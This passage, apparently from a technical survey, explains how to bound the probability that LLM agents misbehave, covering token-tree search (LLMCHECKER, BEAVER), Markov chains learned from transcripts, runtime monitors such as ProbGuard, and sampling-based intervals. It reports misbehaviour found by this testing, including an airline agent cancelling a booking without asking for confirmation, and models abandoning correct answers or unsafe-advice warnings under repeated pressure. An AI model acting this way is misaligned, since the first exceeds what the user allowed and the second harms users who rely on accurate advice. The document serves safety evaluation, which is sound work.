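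AgentEval uses this graph to write tests. Each test replays a conversation up to a chosen node and then does something awkward, such as withdrawing a request just before the agent should ask for confirmation. Across four customer-service agents and five repetitions, people confirmed a fault in 86 test runs. In one run, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The graph made a modest contribution. The full system covered 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checkpoints per agent, and tests written from the same conversations without the graph covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer.

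In principle, a model checker could take such a graph as input, but the counts are too small to give useful probabilities. One graph of the airline agent had 46 activities, and exploration was limited to 12 conversations of at most six turns each, which gives at most 72 replies, or fewer than two per activity on average.

Petri also explores branching conversations. Anthropic developed it as an open-source tool in which an automated agent converses with a target model, using simulated users and tools, and then scores the target's behaviour. In May 2026, development passed to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs' release notes describe conversations that roll back and continue along a different branch. Petri stores replies for reuse separately for each branch, so two branches with identical input can still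 receive different replies. Turn-level exploration needs the same separation, because reusing one stored reply across branches would make a sampled agent look deterministic.

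## Exploring a single reply token by token

A turn-by-turn exploration contains only the replies that the LLM happened to produce, so it can easily miss one with a probability of 1 in 100. Before the LLM writes each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), however, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain around 150,000. Anyone who can read these probabilities can find an unlikely reply without waiting for the LLM to produce it.

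### A reply as a tree

Suppose a user asks the pharmacy assistant "Is ibuprofen safe with my blood thinner?" and the assistant has instructions to answer in a few words. With invented figures, the next-token probabilities might be:

| Text so far | Next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "No" 0.80, "Probably" 0.15, "Yes" 0.03, all others 0.02 |
| No | end of reply 0.95, all others 0.05 |
| Probably | "not" 0.92, "fine" 0.06, all others 0.02 |
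| Probably not | end of reply 0.95, all others 0.05 |

The possible replies form a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and each finished reply is a leaf. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities on the way to its leaf:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

"Probably not" therefore has a probability of 0.15 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.131, where the last factor is the probability that the reply ends there.

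This tree is a Markov chain with no abstraction error, because each state is the complete text so far. But a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 7.6 × 10^25 different five-token texts, so every method in this area has to leave most of the tree unexplored.

### LLMCHECKER

The team that checked LLMs playing Frozen Lake also built a tool for this task. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, introduce LLMCHECKER, which relies on the fact that a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. Over 153 prompts, the three likeliest tokens held more than 90% on average for the Gemma models. The tool works as follows:

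1. Give the LLM a starting text and read its next-token probabilities.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k.
3. Add a state for each token kept, and send the remaining probability to an end state.
4. Give each text a whole-number score, for example for its sentiment or its similarity to a protected text.
5. Repeat for each new text up to a maximum length, then pass the Markov chain and a PCTL formula to Storm.

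One of the formulas asks for the probability that the text scores above 90 for similarity after five tokens. The starting text was the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, so a high score means that the model is reproducing the book. Another check looked for male-associated terms after "The player won because". All the results below are for five new tokens:

| Check | Model | α | k | States | Time to build the tree | Result |
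|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 255,085 | 6.4 hours | 0.0365 |
| Male terms | Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 15 | 188,108 | 5.3 hours | 0.0003 |
| Male terms | Gemma-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Copying | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 1,823 | 138 seconds | 0.33 |
| Copying | Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 5 | 1,843 | 92 seconds | 0.06 |

For Mistral-7B, Storm then needed almost seven more hours to load and check the model. The number of states varies so much because it depends on how concentrated the LLM's probabilities are for each token. These LLMs are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Gemma-7B's zero isn't evidence of balance either, since Gross and colleagues report that it produced no useful output for that starting text.

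### The unexplored probability

With α = 0.8, the tokens kept at each step may hold only 80% of the probability. After five steps, the explored tree may hold as little as 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 of the total, or even less if the limit of k tokens is reached before the kept probability reaches α. If the explored part contains no bad text, the result is zero, but this is only a lower bound on the true probability of bad text.

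The pharmacy example shows how this can hide an obvious violation. Suppose a reply is bad if it contains "Yes" or "fine", and α is 0.9. At the first step, "No" and "Probably" together reach 0.95, so the tool never explores "Yes". It then follows "No" to its end and "Probably" to "Probably not", and finds no bad replies. The result is zero, although the assistant starts its reply with "Yes" in 3% of cases.

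Adding up what the tool discarded gives an upper bound:

- 0.05 at the first step
- 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 after "No"
- 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012 after "Probably"
- 0.138 × 0.05 ≈ 0.007 after "Probably not"

The total is 0.109. In the worst case, all of the discarded texts are bad, so the true probability lies between 0 and 0.109. In general, if b is the probability of the bad texts found and u is the unexplored probability, the true probability p satisfies

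b ≤ p ≤ b + u.

For the copying check, α was 0.9, so the unexplored probability u could be as high as 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41 even if the limit on k never took effect. The true figure could then range from 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B and from 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B. These ranges overlap, so the results don't establish that the larger model copies more. u may be smaller than 0.41, but it may also be larger because k was only 5.

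In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the same three researchers, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), later proved the inequality for trees of this kind. They note that a non-zero result for a violation proves that it can occur, but a zero does not rule it out. They tested their method on a tiny model that lists the manufacturing steps for a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. One version, trained on 15% of the data, was right on every test case when it always chose its most likely token. Yet valid finished plans in its explored trees held only 0.907 of the probability on average. The other 0.093 was unexplored, so the average probability of a valid plan was somewhere between 0.907 and 1. For the best-trained version, the range was 0.974 to 1.

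The obvious remedy is to explore the discarded branches with the highest probability. Five rounds of this reduced the median unexplored probability from 0.048 to 0.035 for a version trained on 30% of the data, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for a version trained on 1%. In the second case, too much of the probability was spread over a huge number of unlikely texts. Dialogue could pose the same problem, since an assistant can phrase the same advice in many ways.

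Spieker and colleagues also return the most likely bad text in the tree. They give each branch a length of −log p, so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and then run a standard shortest-path algorithm. For the version trained on 1%, this produced a plan that began with a finishing operation before the part had been shaped. The plan had a probability of 0.0035, and the model would never have produced it by always choosing the most likely token.

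### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that computes the two bounds as it searches. The tool keeps a list of open texts, which are unfinished and have not yet failed the check. It repeatedly takes the most likely open text, reads the next-token probabilities and sorts the continuations. Those that fail the check count as bad, those that end without failing count as good, and the rest become new open texts. The probability of a bad reply is then at least the total probability of the bad texts and at most 1 minus the total probability of the good ones.

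On the pharmacy example, the search goes like this:

| Text expanded | Good | Bad | Open | Bounds on a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 0.030 to 1 |
| No | 0.760 | 0.030 | 0.210 | 0.030 to 0.240 |
| Probably | 0.760 | 0.039 | 0.201 | 0.039 to 0.240 |
| Probably not | 0.891 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.039 to 0.109 |

The upper bound ends at the same value as before, but the lower bound is now 0.039, because BEAVER tests every continuation it reads, including "Yes" and "Probably fine". Further steps can only narrow the range. The published bounds are for the probability of a good reply, so they must be subtracted from 1 to match this table. In practice, BEAVER discards very unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the uncertain part, so the bounds remain correct.

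The search can drop a bad text early only if the check is prefix-closed, meaning that once a text fails, every continuation of it fails too. Bans on particular words and searches for insecure code patterns have this property, but judgements about medical advice usually don't. "Ibuprofen is fine for most people, but not with your blood thinner" is good advice, but a ban on "fine" would reject it at the third word. A check on meaning has to wait until the reply is finished. A November 2026 revision of BEAVER runs one of its checks, for leaked email addresses, only on finished replies, so it must follow bad texts to the end as well. The check must also always give the same verdict on the same text, which rules out an LLM judge that samples its answers.

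In the original experiments, BEAVER found that Qwen3-4B's probability of solving a mathematics problem, averaged over a set of problems, was between 34.3% and 35.6%, after about 25 runs of the model per problem. Drawing replies and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones gave a range of 34.1% to 43.3% after about 49 runs per problem.

The revision tests five open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a bad reply is certain to exceed 10%, as safe if it is certain not to, and otherwise as undecided. Results for two of the models were:

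| Bad reply | Qwen3-4B: risky / safe / undecided | Gemma-3-12B: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a real email address | 153 / 147 / 0 | 145 / 151 / 4 |
| Contains insecure code | 103 / 54 / 143 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Is toxic | 54 / 142 / 104 | 281 / 1 / 18 |

The prompts deliberately pushed the models towards bad replies, so the counts don't describe ordinary use. The undecided prompts are more relevant here. An email address has few likely variants, and BEAVER settled those prompts in about 19 runs of the model on average. Code and ordinary sentences have many likely variants, and needed about 1,140 and 540 runs respectively. Wadhwa and colleagues found that refusals are particularly hard to certify as safe because the models word them in many ways, each with a small probability. A pharmacy assistant's warnings would probably cause the same difficulty.

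BEAVER's advantage over sampling also varies by task. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky for toxicity while sampling certified 4, even though sampling used about four times as many runs. For insecure code, BEAVER certified 97 and sampling certified 95. On email addresses, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed about 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

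The results also depend on the sampling settings. Many deployed systems favour likely tokens and exclude unlikely ones, which makes the tree smaller. With one such combination of settings, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, while the number of risky ones barely changed (103 to 102). When the model always chose the most likely token, no prompts were undecided, but the number risky for toxicity fell from 52 to 31. A shop should therefore check the settings it uses, since a clean result under one configuration may not hold under another.

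### Looking for very rare replies

BEAVER follows the most likely texts, which is inefficient if the bad reply is extremely rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) instead directs the search towards harmful texts. The method computes the average difference between the LLM's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the same prompt. The search then prefers likely texts whose activations point in the harmful direction. This heuristic cannot make the lower bound wrong, because the bound adds up only the probabilities of harmful texts that the search has found.

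One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for Python packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted a reply as harmful if it named one of three tools. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, while the guided search found some and established a lower bound on their probability of 4.3 × 10^-8, or about one reply in 23 million. Sampling gave an upper bound of 0.092 at 95% confidence. The search proves that a harmful reply is possible and supplies examples for retraining, but the true probability could be negligible or almost one in ten, a range too wide to help much in deciding whether to deploy the model.

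Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, setting its budget by the number of model runs BEAVER had used:

| Task | Model | Risky prompts found by BEAVER | Risky prompts found by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Insecure code | Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity | Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity | Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

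The comparison favors BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only above a probability of 10%, and the guided search targets much lower probabilities. But the guided search's deterministic bound can never certify a prompt as safe, because the bound doesn't count the harmless replies that the search finishes.

### Access to the probabilities

BEAVER needs the LLM's next-token probabilities after any partial reply it chooses. These are easy to get from an open model running on one's own computer, but unavailable through a service that returns only finished text, which is how many companies use the strongest models. In principle, a service could support valid bounds by letting the caller specify the beginning of the reply and returning just the twenty most likely next tokens with their probabilities, since the rest could count as unexplored. The guided search also needs access to the model's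 internal activations.

Even with full access, the probabilities a server returns can vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. The bounds are mathematically certain for the probabilities BEAVER read, but a prompt close to the 10% limit may get a different verdict in another run.

### Why whole conversations are out of reach

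BEAVER's experiments cap replies at 16 or 32 tokens, but a pharmacy assistant might write 100 tokens per reply and 600 in a conversation. If a search keeps 99% of the probability at each token, it may retain as little as 0.99^32 ≈ 0.72 of the total after 32 tokens, 0.37 after 100 and 0.002 after 600. Real losses are often smaller because many tokens are almost certain. Still, the average gap between BEAVER's bounds for Qwen3-4B on insecure code was about 0.25 at 32 tokens.

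The number of trees also multiplies with each turn of a conversation. Suppose the search finds 1,000 finished versions of the first reply, and the user answers each with one fixed message. The second reply then needs 1,000 trees, and the third could need a million. BEAVER averaged 4.2 seconds per prompt on the toxicity task when it processed many prompts at once. At that rate, a million trees would take about 49 days, even with only one possible user message after each reply. Merging similar texts would reduce the number, but each state would no longer determine the next-token probabilities exactly, which is the tree's main advantage.

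Models that reason before answering add another problem, because the answer depends on the long reasoning text before it. To handle this, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each prompt and bounded the answer that followed each one. With a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 7 of 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. The bounds are certain for each sampled piece of reasoning, but any conclusion about the prompt as a whole is statistical.

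A token tree can still help with one step of a turn-by-turn model, such as the rare move from S to Y1, in which the pharmacy assistant approves ibuprofen straight away. If the approving replies share a likely opening such as "Yes", searching the tree would find them quickly and give a lower bound on the move's probability, but only for the transcript in the prompt.

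## Learning a dialogue model from recorded conversations

Token trees give exact figures for one short reply, but a model of whole conversations needs a data source that takes less computation. A deployed agent's transcripts are one such source. They also show how often real users ask again, whereas turn-by-turn exploration relies on an assumed rate. Learning a model from recorded runs is an older idea than LLM agents. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) describes turning logged runs of a system into sequences of true-or-false facts and learning a model from them.

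### From transcripts to transition counts

For a conversational agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect transcripts of complete conversations with the version of the agent under test.
2. Have the labeller read each turn and record which facts hold.
3. Treat turns with the same facts as the same dialogue state.
4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and divide by the number of times the conversation left the first one.
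5. Pass the resulting Markov chain and the formulas to a model checker.

Suppose the shop has 200 transcripts from users who take a blood thinner, with these invented counts:

| Move | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| S to K | 200 of 200 | 1.00 |
| K to N | 196 of 200 | 0.98 |
| K to Y1 | 4 of 200 | 0.02 |
| N to E | 183 of 261 | 0.70 |
| N to N | 65 of 261 | 0.25 |
| N to Y2 | 13 of 261 | 0.05 |

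The probability of harmful approval in this chain is 0.085, which equals the share of transcripts that ended in Y1 or Y2 (17 of 200). The two are always equal if the transcripts are complete and nobody adjusts the counts. The model is therefore useful mainly for questions the shop can't answer directly from the transcripts. For example, users asked again 78 times, and the assistant gave in 13 of those times, or one in six. The shop can use that rate to estimate what would happen with more persistent users.

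The counts contain no move from S to Y1, in which the assistant approves ibuprofen straight away. If the move's true probability is 0.01, 200 conversations will miss it about 13% of the time. A common remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds one to every count, including the zeros. The missing move then gets a probability of 1/202, or about 0.005, and the total probability of harm rises to 0.098, so the assistant no longer meets a limit of 0.09.

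Someone also has to decide which moves get the extra count. Adding one to the count for every pair of states would create a move from S to Y2, in which the assistant reverses advice it never gave. If a program always asks about other medicines first, the move from S to Y1 shouldn't get the extra count either.

Labelling errors have a similar effect. The 200 transcripts contain 261 warnings against ibuprofen. A labeller that mistook 1% of them for approvals would add two or three harmful conversations to the 17 real ones.

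### Why active learning is hard with an LLM

Counting moves in existing transcripts is passive learning. In active learning, the program chooses which conversations to have. The classic algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assumes a teacher who can say whether a given sequence belongs to the behaviour being learned and whether a proposed machine is correct.

L* stores the answers to its queries in a table. For the pharmacy assistant, a row could stand for the messages a user has sent so far, and a column for some further messages. Each cell records whether the assistant approves ibuprofen after the row's messages followed by the column's. Rows with identical entries count as the same state. Once the table is complete enough, L* builds a candidate state machine from it. The teacher either accepts the machine or returns a message sequence for which it gives the wrong result,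 and L* extends the table and tries again.

No such teacher exists for a deployed agent. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains that when a system's workings are hidden, the first kind of question becomes a test on the system, and further testing can only approximate an answer to the second.

Random replies cause a worse problem, because L* requires each cell to have one fixed answer. Suppose six rows should have the same entry in some column, and the assistant gives in to one request in six. With one test per cell, all six entries agree only about a third of the time. When they differ, L* creates states that don't exist.

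*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) notes that researchers have extended L\* to Markov decision processes. However, estimating probabilities requires repeating each test many times. For a machine with six states and five kinds of user message, the L\* table needs up to 31 rows. With five columns and 300 conversations per cell, filling it would take up to 46,500 conversations. Active learning could still be worthwhile for a few situations that users rarely create, such as a fifth request for ibuprofen.

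### Building a machine from agent traces

Transcripts contain only positive examples, meaning things the agent did. They never list what it cannot do, and no algorithm can recover the exact machine from positive examples alone in every case. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, therefore aim for a simpler machine that records which activity can directly follow which. They build it in three steps:

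1. Put all the runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch until they first differ.
2. Merge all points in the tree that the agent reached by the same activity.
3. Delete any transition that occurred only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The machine has one state per activity plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

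The first two steps produce opposite errors. Suppose the pharmacy's records contain two conversations:

- The user mentions a blood thinner, the assistant warns against ibuprofen, the user asks about the dose, and the assistant repeats the warning.
- The user takes nothing else, the assistant approves ibuprofen, the user asks about the dose, and the assistant confirms the approval.

The prefix tree contains only these two conversations, so it does not cover a user who asks about the dose twice or how the assistant might respond. After merging, both questions about the dose lead to the same state. The model now contains a path in which the assistant warns a user who takes a blood thinner, is asked about the dose and then approves ibuprofen. Neither transcript contains this contradiction, and the real assistant might never produce it. A model checker would still report it, and someone would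 have to replay the path on the agent to find out whether the agent produces it.

More data reduces the first error. If every transition in the true machine appears in a conversation with probability at least p, Cho and colleagues show that

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent conversations are enough to observe all r transitions with probability at least 1 − δ. For the seven moves of the pharmacy model, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 495 conversations. The difficulty is that nobody knows p for a move that has never occurred. The third step also works against verification, because a harmful approval that happened once may be exactly what the checker should find.

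More data doesn't correct the second error if the merging rule stays the same. The machines rejected every random sequence of activities and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. But when Cho and colleagues deleted a single activity from a real run, the machines rejected only 61% to 98% of the results, depending on the dataset. This is a weakness when checking rules such as "check the policy before refunding", which an agent violates by skipping a step.

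### What the machines predict

Cho and colleagues tested whether their machines help an LLM predict an agent's next activity. GPT-4.1-mini received either the machine's probabilities and common continuations or Agent Workflow Memory, which summarises successful runs. The share of correct predictions on eight datasets was:

| Dataset | Task | Workflow memory | Learned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web navigation | 65.5% | 81.2% |
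| SWE-smith | Coding | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 52.9% | 65.1% |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| ATBench | Agent safety | 47.8% | 62.5% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 55.0% | 70.7% |

The gain depends on how the prompt presents the machine. Three fuller descriptions scored 49.2% to 52.2% on the retail data, slightly below workflow memory. Cho and colleagues had used the same data to choose the format.

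AUROC measures failure prediction as the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using features from the machines reached 0.941 on the telecom data, 0.894 on ATBench and 0.799 on SWE-agent. Checking only whether a run fits the machine was no better than guessing, since failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. The machine can also add little to what the activity sequence provides. In a matched comparison on SWE-agent, features tied to the machine's states scored 0.813, while features of the activity sequence alone scored 0.793.

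One state machine built from the runs of four LLMs on tau2-bench could replay each LLM's runs completely. The LLMs differed only in how often they took each transition. The possible transitions may therefore reveal little about which LLM is safer, and their probabilities matter more.

These machines are also too coarse to find contradictions. Their activities come mainly from the names of the tools an agent calls, and ordinary messages are labelled only by sender and type. A message promising a refund and one refusing it would get the same label, so finding contradictions requires a labeller that reads the text.

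### Letting an LLM choose the labels

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to categorize the steps in recorded runs. The LLM first reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for what the agent observed after them. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it assigns each step in every run one action category and one observation category.

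ATLAS passes the labelled runs to Alergia, a 1994 algorithm that also starts from a prefix tree. Alergia merges two points only if what happened after them is statistically similar. With enough pharmacy transcripts, it would keep the two questions about the dose separate, because warnings follow one and approvals follow the other. With only a few transcripts, it might not detect the difference. Avoiding false merges can also leave more states, with fewer observations for each. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, Alergia produced up to six times as many states as their own rule.

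Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied ATLAS to an agent that tests computer security, running it 20 times on each of 12 practice machines. One of the resulting Markov chains had 57 states. Each run had at most 20 turns, so this chain was estimated from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state, and many of its probabilities must be rough.

There is still good evidence that the chains contain workable strategies. When a program used them to suggest one step at a time to a 14-billion-parameter model, the model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 without help. These runs didn't test whether the chains' probabilities are accurate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal model checking of the chains to future work.

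A model shared between runs can also be wrong when it is learned from very few examples. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) learns from 2 to 10 successful runs and treats any state that all of them pass through as essential. In a synthetic test, its system learned from three runs and correctly separated 11 successful runs from 14 failed ones. In the pharmacy example, however, if the assistant asks about other medicines in all three transcripts, the system would treat that question as essential and reject a good conversation in which the user mentions the blood thinner without being asked.

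### A Markov chain for changing answers

The closest published test of a learned chain on conversational pressure uses a chain with two states, "correct" and "incorrect". He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked LLMs multiple-choice questions and then repeated one follow-up message in each of the next nine turns. The message was "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", and it never contained new information.

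They counted changes of answer in 80% of the data and used the rest for validation. If c is the probability of changing from correct to incorrect, d the probability of the opposite change, and aᵢ the accuracy at turn i, the chain predicts

aᵢ₊₁ = (1 − c)aᵢ + d(1 − aᵢ).

Over many turns, this approaches d/(c + d). For mathematics questions with "Think again", predicted and observed accuracy at turn 10 differed by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini's accuracy had fallen from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point, so the prediction error was fairly large relative to the change. When He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without a follow-up message, accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8%, which suggests that the follow-up messages caused most of the decline.

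Both models are old, and the method is more informative than the scores. The chain's long-run predictions are less reliable than its turn-10 figures, because nobody ran the conversations long enough to test them. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the chain predicts it will eventually fall to 25.8%.

A chain can also predict badly if one state contains different kinds of conversation. Suppose the pharmacy assistant never gives in to half of its users, perhaps because of how they phrase the request, and gives in to the other half with probability 1/3 per request. At the first repeat request, it gives in to one in six users. A chain that applies this rate to every request predicts that the assistant will have given in to 84% of users after ten requests. The true figure is 49%, because half of the users never succeed.

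### Passing the learned model to a checker

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) applies the whole procedure to a running agent. A developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a function call that logs each transition. AgentGuard uses these logs to update a Markov decision process, and Storm periodically checks the model against PCTL formulas. If a probability crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can raise an alarm or trigger an automatic response.

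Koohestani demonstrates this on an agent that repairs software but reports no measurements of accuracy or benefit. The actions in the model are the agent's own tool calls, and the maximum probability of success assumes that the agent always picks the best action in the model. It is therefore an upper limit and may be far above what the agent achieves. For dialogue, it would be more useful to treat the user's messages as the actions and the agent's replies as the random outcomes. The maximum probability of harm would then describe the worst possible user who makes only moves that appear in the logs. A follow-up paper, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), derives the states from execution logs so that developers needn't define them by hand.

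*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain instead. The chain's states come from the facts in a safety rule, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard applies Laplace smoothing only to transitions that an expert considers possible. The PRISM model checker then computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and ProbGuard intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

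They tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

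Warning the agent looks like the best compromise here, but one run in seven was still unsafe. False alarms may also be common. In a separate test on a driving system without an LLM, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe journeys at a threshold of 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

Thirty runs are far too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that bounding the error in the learned probabilities at 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task. That guarantee would cover only errors from limited data. If the states leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour, the result can be wrong however many runs there are.

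### Checking the model on held-out conversations

A modeller can look for such errors by setting some transcripts aside before choosing labels and states, then testing the finished model on them. Holding out whole conversations works best, because turns from the same conversation resemble one another. Recent conversations are particularly useful, since users and agents change.

The simplest test is to replay each held-out conversation through the model and measure the share of moves completed before the first one the model doesn't allow. Cho and colleagues' machines averaged at least 0.997 on every dataset. But a model that allowed every move would score 1, so the modeller should also check that the model rejects shuffled conversations and conversations missing an important step.

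Replay doesn't test the probabilities. For these, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two checks. One compares how long successful runs take in the model and in the data. The other asks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. It compares the chain with a version that remembers two states, using

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well the one-state and two-state versions fit the data (their log-likelihoods), and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of adjustable probabilities. A negative Δ means that the longer memory improves the fit by enough to justify the extra probabilities, so the modeller should split some states.

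On 15 artificial datasets in which the previous state affected the next one, the memory check detected this dependence every time, while comparing run lengths never did. Agreement on an overall result, such as accuracy at turn 10, is therefore weak evidence that a chain describes individual conversations correctly.

In a test on seven further artificial datasets, with 200 runs for learning and 200 held out for testing, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. But a Markov chain had generated those runs, so the test shows only that the method can recover a chain when there is one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves the same test on real agent runs to future work.

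Rare harms are the hardest to check this way. If the shop holds out 40 conversations and the model predicts harm in 8.5% of them, the shop should expect three or four harmful conversations. Any count from one to seven would be consistent with the prediction, so the test could expose only a very large error.

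## Estimating the probability of a bad conversation by sampling

A learned model can be wrong in ways that a small set of held-out conversations does not reveal. If the shop only wants to know how often conversations go wrong, it can skip the model and hold a few hundred complete conversations with the real agent. It can then count the bad ones and calculate how far the observed rate may be from the true rate.

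This approach is called statistical model checking. It needs only a system that someone can run, as *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains. The exact calculation on the pharmacy model required a known Markov chain, but sampling works even if the agent's next reply depends on the whole transcript.

### From conversations to an interval

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a distribution over conversations. This covers what users ask, how they react to each reply and how many turns a conversation may last.
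2. Draw a set number of conversations from it independently, using the agent exactly as the shop will deploy it.
3. Judge whether each conversation contains the forbidden pattern.
4. Use the number of conversations and the number of bad ones to compute an interval for the true rate.

The first step has to specify how the user behaves. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method fails on models where some choices have probabilities and others don't, because a simulation still has to make the others, and the result depends on how it makes them. If the shop doesn't know how often customers ask again, it has to assume a rate or take a separate sample for each kind of customer.

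The estimate also assumes that runs are independent. Ten conversations of 30 turns count as ten runs, not 300, because turns in the same conversation influence one another. Runs are also not independent if the assistant remembers earlier test conversations.

For the last step, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Suppose k of n conversations are bad, and let X be the number of bad conversations in a new sample of n. At 95% confidence, the ends of the interval, p_L and p_U, satisfy

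P(X ≥ k, if the true rate is p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k, if the true rate is p_U) = 0.025.

The interval therefore leaves out only rates that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. If many people repeated the whole procedure, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

In the earlier pharmacy example, 17 of 200 conversations ended in harmful approval, an observed rate of 0.085 with an interval from 0.050 to 0.133. The interval contains the limit of 0.09, so the assistant neither passes nor fails. If its true rate is 0.085, the shop would need about 12,000 conversations to have even a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.09. Sampling works much better when the true rate is far from the limit.

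The same interval works for any yes-or-no outcome. Wadhwa and colleagues used it to extend BEAVER's results from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. From BEAVER's verdicts on the 300 email-address prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution those prompts were drawn from is risky for each of the five models. The statistical uncertainty comes only from the choice of prompts.

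### When every conversation is clean

If the true rate of bad conversations is p, the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. For 300 clean conversations,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or just under 1%. This is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper end. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits it between the ends and gives 1.2%. A handy approximation to the one-sided limit is 3/n.

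A common textbook formula calculates a 95% confidence interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 300 conversations without a failure, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the agent could never fail. Budde and colleagues classify this formula as unsound because its intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows.

Showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of conversations, and any failure along the way raises the number:

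| Bad conversations in the sample | Sample needed to show a rate below 1% | Sample needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

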